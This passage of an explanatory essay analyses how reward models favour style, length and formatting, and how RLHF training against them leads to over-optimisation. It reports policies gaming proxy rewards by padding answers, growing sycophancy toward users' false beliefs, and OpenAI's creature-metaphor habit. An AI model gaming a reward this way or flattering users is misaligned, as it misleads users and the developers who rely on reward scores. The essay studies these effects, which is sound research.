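| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |

On average, the reward models scored the voter's choice higher in only 32.8% of pairs. Because of how the pairs were chosen, this doesn't show that the models favour length and formatting more than voters do. Suppose voters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A model that always picked the longer answer would predict their votes as well as possible, but it would score 0% on a set containing only votes for shorter answers. Adding a matching set of votes for longer answers would show whether the models pick the longer answer more often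 than voters do overall. The test also sets style against voters' preferences rather than correctness, since the voter's choice may be factually wrong.

The differences between models are more informative, since all five judged the same pairs. InternLM2-7B did best on Arena-StyleConflict and worst on JudgeBiasBench, while the Skywork model came first on the other two benchmarks and second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. A single "style bias" score would hide these changes in ranking.

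Style affects nearly all of these models' choices, but not always in the same direction. In the 2024 results, SOLAR did 12 points better when the right answer had the plainer style, while the Skywork model did 42 points worse. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers, but only 6% of the time on mathematics problems.

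Models trained in the same way can appear to have opposite preferences on different tests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B chose the longer response against the voter in 77% of the Arena pairs, although the three Skywork models from the same series penalised padding on GSM8K. The difference between added content and padding could explain this, and may also explain why Arena's voters and the crowdworkers disagreed about length. It would therefore be misleading to call such a model biased "towards length" or "against length" without saying what the extra words contain.

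## Where does the preference for style come from?

Reward models favour different styles partly because they start from different language models and are trained on different datasets, which record different people's choices. Any of these can introduce a preference for style, and fitting the model's scores to those choices can strengthen it. Collecting more data would help with some of these causes, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

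### Raters miss errors in confident answers

People who compare answers rarely check every claim, so an answer's tone may affect whether they notice a mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. The models wrote each response either with no style instruction or with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use complex language or to use simple language.

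Crowdworkers, who were advised to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked the responses they thought contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. Both columns below leave out responses where the language model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
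|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers flagged cautious responses about three times as often as authoritative ones, although the researchers found errors in only half as many. Crowdworkers also missed most cases in which an authoritative response misstated something from the prompt. They flagged this error in 2.6% of authoritative responses, while the researchers found it in 19.3%.

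The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 authoritative responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates may not differ much. But even if the rates were equal, the crowdworkers should have flagged both kinds of response about equally often. A bigger weakness is that the hidden instructions produced new responses instead of restyling the same one. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may have made their mistakes easier to find and could explain some of the effect.

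Complex language didn't hide factual errors in the same way. Crowdworkers flagged errors in complex and simple responses about equally often, and the researchers found slightly fewer in the complex ones. Complex language may have hidden repetition, though, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex responses and the crowdworkers in 3.2%.

Raters may also give too little weight to the errors they do notice. In a separate experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten kinds of error and another group rate the responses' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer was associated with the largest drop in the quality rating, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt were associated with much smaller drops.

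First impressions could explain some of this. The researchers sometimes showed raters a response that the same language model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, neither of which depends on the prompt. Their bad impression of the response may have made them see errors that weren't there, and a good impression could similarly make raters overlook real ones.

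Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. In a newer analysis of votes, LMArena found signs that voters prefer cheerful replies. It didn't check the replies for errors, so the analysis can't show whether the cheerful tone made voters miss any.

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't solve this, and taking a majority vote can make it worse. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with incentives to be careful, which changes how people judge.

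### Imbalances in the data

Raters' choices leave patterns in the data, whatever their reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

The figure for jargon is surprising, because crowdworkers chose the technical version in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. The Skywork collection pools several datasets with different labellers, so the gap may have more than one cause. The most likely cause is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, whereas GPT-4o's rewrites added only the jargon. The reward models learned from ordinary answers and chose the technical rewrite 47.5% of the time, which is much closer to the pattern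 in their training data than to the crowdworkers' choices.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using, on average, four of 32 recurring features. A language model read examples of each feature and described it in plain words. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

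| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing, without criticism | +12 points |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 points |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
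| PRISM | A definitive opinion instead of neutrality | −8 points |

The preference for structured formatting was consistent across datasets, but preferences about tone often conflicted. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often pool several datasets, so the styles a reward model favours may depend on which datasets they choose and how much of each they use.

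How developers generate the responses also matters, because a dataset can only show preferences about features that differ within its pairs. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed a lot in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those responses differed more in content and less in style, so they give a reward model fewer chances to learn about style.

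Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, so the table describes preferences that correctness could not settle. The estimates also don't show that a feature caused people to choose a response, though a reward model can learn the association whether or not it is causal.

### When a language model supplies the labels

Many preference labels come from language models, which are cheaper than human raters but have their own biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model preferences for length. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, the responses people chose averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average for those they rejected. In AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the chosen responses averaged 325 words, 36% more than the 239-word average for the rejected ones, though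 the prompts and responses also differed between the two sets.

A more direct test used pairs of responses that were identical except for one pattern, with 200 pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, and the versions with emoji or a link 87% of the time each. Zhang and colleagues didn't show these pairs to people, but emoji had almost no weight in LMArena's analysis of human votes. A reward model trained on a language model's labels could therefore learn a preference that few users share, and more labels from the same judge would reinforce it.

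The way developers ask for the labels may also matter. For UltraFeedback, another dataset, GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average rating determined which response was chosen. The chosen responses were only 13% longer than the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating specific qualities first reduced the influence of format. However, UltraFeedback also used different prompts and responses, so this comparison can't confirm their explanation.

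Even a few biased labels can have a large effect on a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, of which there were at most 71,600. They then added small numbers of pairs that differed only in format, in which the formatted version was always labelled as the better one.

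| Share of biased pairs added | Chooses the list | Chooses the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The first addition was about 100 pairs at most, yet it raised the preference for lists by 20 percentage points. A likely reason is that nothing in the remaining data contradicted it. Tens of thousands of pairs without lists can teach a reward model a lot about good answers, but they can't teach it that a list is sometimes the worse choice. So a larger dataset doesn't necessarily dilute a small bias, and what would help is pairs in which the plain version wins. (Whether adding such pairs works in practice is a separate question.)

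### How a mild tendency becomes a rule

Even a reward model that learns people's choices perfectly can turn a mild preference into a much more consistent one. Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards converts the 65.5% figure for structured answers into a difference in reward:

r(structured) − r(unstructured) = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

If two answers differ only in structure, the structured one scores 0.64 higher. A reward model with this gap is perfectly calibrated, because the formula converts 0.64 back into a 65.5% chance that a labeller will choose the structured answer. But anyone who uses the model to pick the better answer will take the one with the higher score, so they will pick the structured answer every time, even though labellers choose it only about two-thirds of the time.

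The size of the gap still matters when the answers differ in other ways, because an unstructured answer wins if its content scores over 0.64 more than the structured answer's. This is unlikely in rewritten pairs, since the rewriter tries to keep the content the same. If the remaining differences made the reward gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.64 would make the structured version win about 90% of the time. This would be enough to explain the 89.5% skew rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, though it doesn't prove that their reward models had such a bonus.

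This consistency does little harm when nearly everyone wants structure, as the crowdworkers did, but it matters when people disagree. The 65.5% could mean that everyone slightly prefers structure, or that 65.5% of people always want it and the rest always want prose. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, but in the second, selecting the highest-scoring response gives more than a third of people the version they like less every time. People did disagree in Community Alignment, where the choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists divided them more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs, even though the dataset leaned strongly towards lists.

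More data would measure the 0.64 more precisely but wouldn't change this, because a small gap would still decide a tie. Keeping the disagreement would require information about who is asking, or a way of choosing responses that doesn't always take the highest score.

### Causes of quality and their companions

Labels don't record why an answer won, so two reward models can fit the same data equally well while rewarding different features. Consider a dataset in which the more accurate answer always has headings and the less accurate one never does. One reward model could add 1 point for accuracy alone, and another could add 1 point for headings alone. Both would predict that labellers choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time, so they would have the same loss on every pair.

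The two reward models disagree only when an accurate answer is plain or an inaccurate one has headings. In the February 1900 example, the first would score the plain, correct answer higher, and the second would score the polished, wrong one higher. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that preference data does not fully determine the true reward, however large the sample is, and that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from one that matters. Both reward models would fit a million more pairs like the existing ones equally well.

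Real datasets are less extreme, since some accurate answers are plain. If the more accurate answer has the headings in 950 of 1,000 pairs and the less accurate one has them in the other 50, only those 50 pairs can separate the two effects. More data of the same kind helps a little, because it includes more of these exceptions. But raters are also most likely to overlook a confident, well-presented mistake in these pairs. If they judge many of them wrongly, the reward model will learn to give headings more weight than accuracy.

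The reward model's own ability also limits what it can learn. If it can't distinguish correct programs from buggy ones, it can't lower its loss by rewarding correctness, however clearly the labels favour it, but it can still do so by rewarding formatting that tends to accompany correct programs. Such substitutes become less useful as the model gets better at recognising errors. Training it on pairs of answers that are identical except for planted errors could help it improve.

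Movva and colleagues found a similar correlation in the content of responses. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that people were rejecting remarks about sustainability that had little to do with the prompt. A dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could nonetheless learn to penalise the topic itself, and then mark down a good answer to someone who had asked how to make their home greener. Style carries the same risk, since a reward model that learned from unhelpful evasions could penalise a well-founded "I'm not sure".

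### Habits of the underlying language model

Since a reward model usually starts as a language model, it may inherit some of that model's habits.

One possible sign is the correlation, mentioned earlier, between rewards and the writing styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* measured this with 4,800 responses from 24 language models. It calculated how probable each response was, per byte of text, under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It then subtracted from each model's result the median of the other nine, so that a high value meant the response resembled that model's writing in particular and wasn't just predictable text.

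The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for each of the five reward models. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so the reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of some language models and lower rewards to text typical of others.

That doesn't establish where the sensitivity came from. The researchers suggest that reward models may acquire it from preference data, since Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses in public datasets. To test whether reward models inherit it from the language models they are built on, researchers would have to train reward models from different language models on the same preferences.

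*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces biases in reward models to pretraining, though it studies values rather than style. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In earlier work on one-word answers, some of the same researchers had noticed that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured different answers for the "greatest thing ever". The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

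The newer work tested ten reward models on 54 prompts. With positive prompts, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma language model gave to these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. This is much better evidence of inheritance than the correlations with writing style, because only the starting model differed.

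There is little evidence about where the preference for style itself comes from. Christian and colleagues compared how likely the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models were to begin their one-word answers with each token. Among the tokens Gemma was more likely to use, the biggest difference was for the pair of asterisks that opens bold text, ahead of even "Love". The two language models therefore differ in how they format answers, but the researchers didn't test whether reward models inherit that difference.

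A reward model may also inherit a preference for style from the language model it starts as. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of pairs, although its preference data contained no bold text. It had started as a Llama model that often used bold text in its own answers. But with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the Llama model also wrote many lists, for which the reward model showed no preference (51%).

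More preference data is most likely to reduce the preference for style when that preference is inherited, because new data can gradually override what the model started with. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. A gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserved the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved that model's preferences.

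Style preferences may take less data to override than these values did. Christian and colleagues say that RLHF handles style and tone effectively, whereas values persist. But new data can only replace an inherited preference with the preference in its own labels. If those labels also favour bold text, as LMArena's votes do, adding more of them would strengthen the inherited preference.

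## What happens when a model is trained against such a reward?

Training against a reward that favours style makes a policy's answers more stylish. It is less clear whether the answers also get worse. They may improve even if much of the training goes toward style, or they may improve for a while and then lose that gain. We can distinguish these two cases with a little algebra.

### A case simple enough to solve

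Suppose every answer has a quality q and an amount of style s, both measured from the reference policy's average, and the reward is

r = q + b·s

where b is the extra reward for one unit of style. Suppose also that q and s are jointly Gaussian under the reference policy, which means that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves it sideways without changing its width, so only the averages change:

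change in mean style = (Cov(q, s) + b·Var(s)) / β

change in mean quality = (Var(q) + b·Cov(q, s)) / β

Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the policy's better answers tend to have more style. The KL divergence from the reference policy is Var(r) / (2β²).

Now let b and both variances be 1, and let quality and style be uncorrelated. Write t for 1/β, the strength of optimisation. Mean quality and mean style both rise by t, and the KL divergence is t². Rewarding quality alone would raise mean quality by √2·t at the same KL divergence, so the reward that favours style achieves 1/√2, or 71%, of the available gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gain cannot exceed √(2·KL) standard deviations when true rewards are Gaussian, so no training method could raise mean quality by more than √2·t at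 that KL divergence.

Here the reward rises by 2t but quality rises by only t, so half of the rise in reward reflects no gain in quality. Quality never stops rising, but it improves more slowly, and users also get bolder or longer answers, a change they neither like nor dislike.

A correlation between quality and style changes how much quality improves under training. If the correlation is 0.5, training achieves 87% of the available gain, because selecting for style also selects for quality. A negative correlation can make quality fall from the start. With b at 2 and a correlation of −0.6, mean quality changes by (1 − 1.2)·t, or −0.2t. Such a decline requires both a strong preference for style and a policy whose most polished answers tend to be its worst.

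### When the extra style has a cost

Users in that example didn't care about style. Suppose instead that they like the amount the reference policy uses and dislike departures from it, so that the true value of an answer is

v = q − 0.1·s²

After optimisation, mean style is t and its variance is still 1, so the average of s² rises from 1 to 1 + t². The net gain in true value is t − 0.1·t².

| t | β | KL divergence | Gain in reward | Gain in true value |
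|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 64 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 144 | 24 | −2.4 |

Answer quality peaks at t = 5 and falls back to its starting level by t = 10. After that, the policy is worse than it was before training. The reward climbs at the same rate throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

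The net gain peaks and then falls because the style penalty is squared. If each unit of style subtracted a constant 0.1, the net gain would be 0.9t, which never peaks. The squared penalty is probably closer to how padding works, since one unnecessary sentence takes a second to skip but ten unnecessary paragraphs can make the answer hard to find.

It may be more realistic to assume that users want somewhat more style than the reference policy supplies. If their ideal is two units above its average, the net gain becomes 1.4t − 0.1t², which peaks at t = 7. This version of the problem is harder to detect because in the audit data (the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model), people would choose the more styled answer most of the time, and the reward model would correctly score it higher. The problem begins with answers that have more style than almost any in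 the audit data.

So a style preference only wastes optimisation when users don't mind the extra style. It does harm when extra style makes answers increasingly worse for users and training goes far enough to reach that region, or when the policy's styled answers are already its worse ones. All of this assumes that attributes follow bell curves that extend forever, but real attributes have limits, such as the point at which all of an answer's text is bold.

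### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

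The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted it well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − k·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − k·log d)

Here a sets the early gain and k sets how fast it decays, and both differ by method. In the worked case the KL divergence is t², so d equals t and the net gain is d·(1 − 0.1·d), which is the best-of-n formula. The match shows that a preference for style would be enough to cause a decline, but it doesn't establish that style caused this one, because other kinds of error could produce the same curve.

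Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Even at n = 60,000, the policy is not very far from the reference policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), whereas the worked case peaks at 25 nats. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, although the researchers warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to make it worse.

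Larger proxy reward models and more training data slowed the decay. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Raising the KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so in these experiments the penalty limited the decay but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian noise in the reward can't explain the fall, because such noise only wastes optimisation effort, as in the first worked case. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could learn to score longer answers higher without limit. In other experiments with the same prompts, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when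 a short one would have been better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the logarithm may not matter much. Policies with less capacity, because of either a smaller model or a tighter KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

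Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gain. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow only as fast as the logarithm of the dataset's size.

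In both sets of experiments, a reward model defined true quality. If that gold model had scored long answers too highly, a policy that learned to pad its answers would have counted as a success. The curves therefore measure the harm from learning the labels imperfectly, but not the harm from labels that reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. It is a serious limitation for studying style, because raters' own taste for confident answers is part of the problem.

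### Rare errors of enormous size

In the Gaussian case, answers with very high rewards are so rare that a policy has to move a long way from the reference model to produce them reliably. The KL penalty relies on this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

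For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 1,500. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy, raises its average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. With Gaussian errors of similar spread, the same divergence would allow a rise of about 0.5. Even rarer answers give the same gain with less divergence. Answers with errors above 100,000 need to appear only 0.01% of the time to raise the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats.

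In at least 99% of cases, this policy's answers are no different from before, so their true quality has hardly changed. The reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search found some high-scoring strings of tokens, but the Llama model was very unlikely to write them. Training it to use the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the reward by about 0.02. These results are good evidence about ordinary responses but weaker evidence about the extremes, because nobody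 can search every possible string.

I doubt that a preference for style is ever heavy-tailed in this sense, since answers have a maximum length and limited room for headings. Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors is therefore more useful here. They prove that with such errors, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores nevertheless fell, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors were not independent of quality.

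The worked case in which style reduces the value to users is an example of such dependence. The reward's error is b·s and the loss of value is 0.1·s², so more style raises the error and lowers the value. Kwa and colleagues give a different example, in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes random errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large upward errors. Something similar could happen if a reward model scored excellent answers accurately but ranked the rest by polish.

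### How much of the gain was length?

Early experiments with open data suggest the waste could be very large. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Answers got longer in all three settings they tested: web questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels from upvotes (Stack), and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD).

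To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length in bands of 20 tokens and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain that remained couldn't come from a shift to longer answers. They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to a target.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
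|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the WebGPT questions, nearly all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. In all three settings, training with a reward based on token count worked about as well as training with a reward model learned from tens of thousands of preferences.

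The judges, simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, may have favoured long answers, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained only on length wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward, and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Training towards a length must therefore have changed the answers in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

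The longer answers may also have contained more information. Reber and colleagues' rewrites suggest that this explains much of the apparent length bias in newer reward models, so Singhal and colleagues' percentages are best read as a description of reward models in 2023.

Training can also amplify a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the reward models they had biased towards lists and bold text. Policies trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers used more of both than the model they started from, even when the reward model's training data contained no such formatting.

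Online training, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, amplified the formatting further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, online DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds added more. Each new round starts with a policy that already writes more lists, so there are more lists for the reward model to score highly.

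### Why a measured effect doesn't predict behaviour

The effect that RATE and similar methods estimate corresponds to b in the worked case. But the change in mean style, (Cov(q, s) + b·Var(s)) / β, also depends on Cov(q, s) and Var(s), which are properties of the policy's own outputs.

Even with b at zero, training increases a style feature such as length if the policy's better answers happen to have more of it. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that the reward favours length. Conversely, a reward that favours formality won't make a policy's answers more formal if they are all equally formal to begin with, because training has no variation in formality to select from.

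Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version that doesn't need bell curves. For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that have it. When optimisation is weak,

change in share ≈ p·(1 − p)·(difference in mean reward) / β

The product p·(1 − p) is the variance of the attribute. It is largest when half of the answers have the attribute and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. The table shows the exact share of the optimal policy's answers that have the attribute, if the attribute adds 0.5 to the reward and answers with and without it are otherwise alike.

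| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 1.5% | 69% |

A test on counterfactual pairs would measure the same effect, 0.5, in every cell. With weak optimisation, only the common attribute changes noticeably. With strong optimisation, an attribute that appeared in one answer in 10,000 can come to appear in most answers, which would surprise a developer who had judged it too rare to matter.

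Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the change using questions in which the user had a false belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-n selection to a different model's answers, agreement became more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the others. An average over all the prompts could easily have suggested that the reward discouraged agreement, while training made the policy more sycophantic on about a third of them.

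Mean rewards can also be misleading when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. If most flattering answers score poorly but a few score extremely well, weak optimisation reduces flattery, but it can return as optimisation gets stronger.

The variance of a reward model's scores also affects the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, training improves the policy very slowly, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In some of their experiments, training on a learned reward with higher variance led to better results than training directly on the true reward.

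If a reward model barely penalises mistakes, most of the variation in its scores may come from presentation, so training may mainly change presentation. For instance, URM-LLaMa-3-8B lowered the score of the answer about Schrödinger's cat by 0.01 for a wrong word and raised it by 0.19 for an extra phrase. If a policy initially gets the word right half the time and, independently, adds the phrase half the time, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 would add the phrase 87% of the time and get the word right 52% of the time.

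### The goblins

OpenAI's models are an unusually clear example of how the effect of a small stylistic reward can spread. Beginning with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, they increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful personality.

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words had been rare, so the increases didn't look alarming.

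Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could have explained some of that, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

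That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. It also isn't a causal estimate, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. OpenAI describes the source only as a reward signal, so it may have been a judge with written instructions rather than a reward model in the narrow sense used here. That difference would change little else in this account.

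OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions as in samples with them. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit learned in one will stay out of the other.

Later training reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on such examples raises the share, shown in the table above, from which the next round starts. No single round would look dramatic if each tripled the odds of a creature metaphor, but three rounds would multiply them by 27.

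OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. When OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction that OpenAI added to Codex as a stopgap, which was not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's request.

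OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, which I think is part of why the reward went wrong. A metaphor that is charming once is tiresome by the tenth conversation, so the annoyance grows with use, much like the squared term in the worked case. A reward that scores each answer separately can't measure that annoyance, because no individual answer contains the repetition.

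### The GPT-4o update

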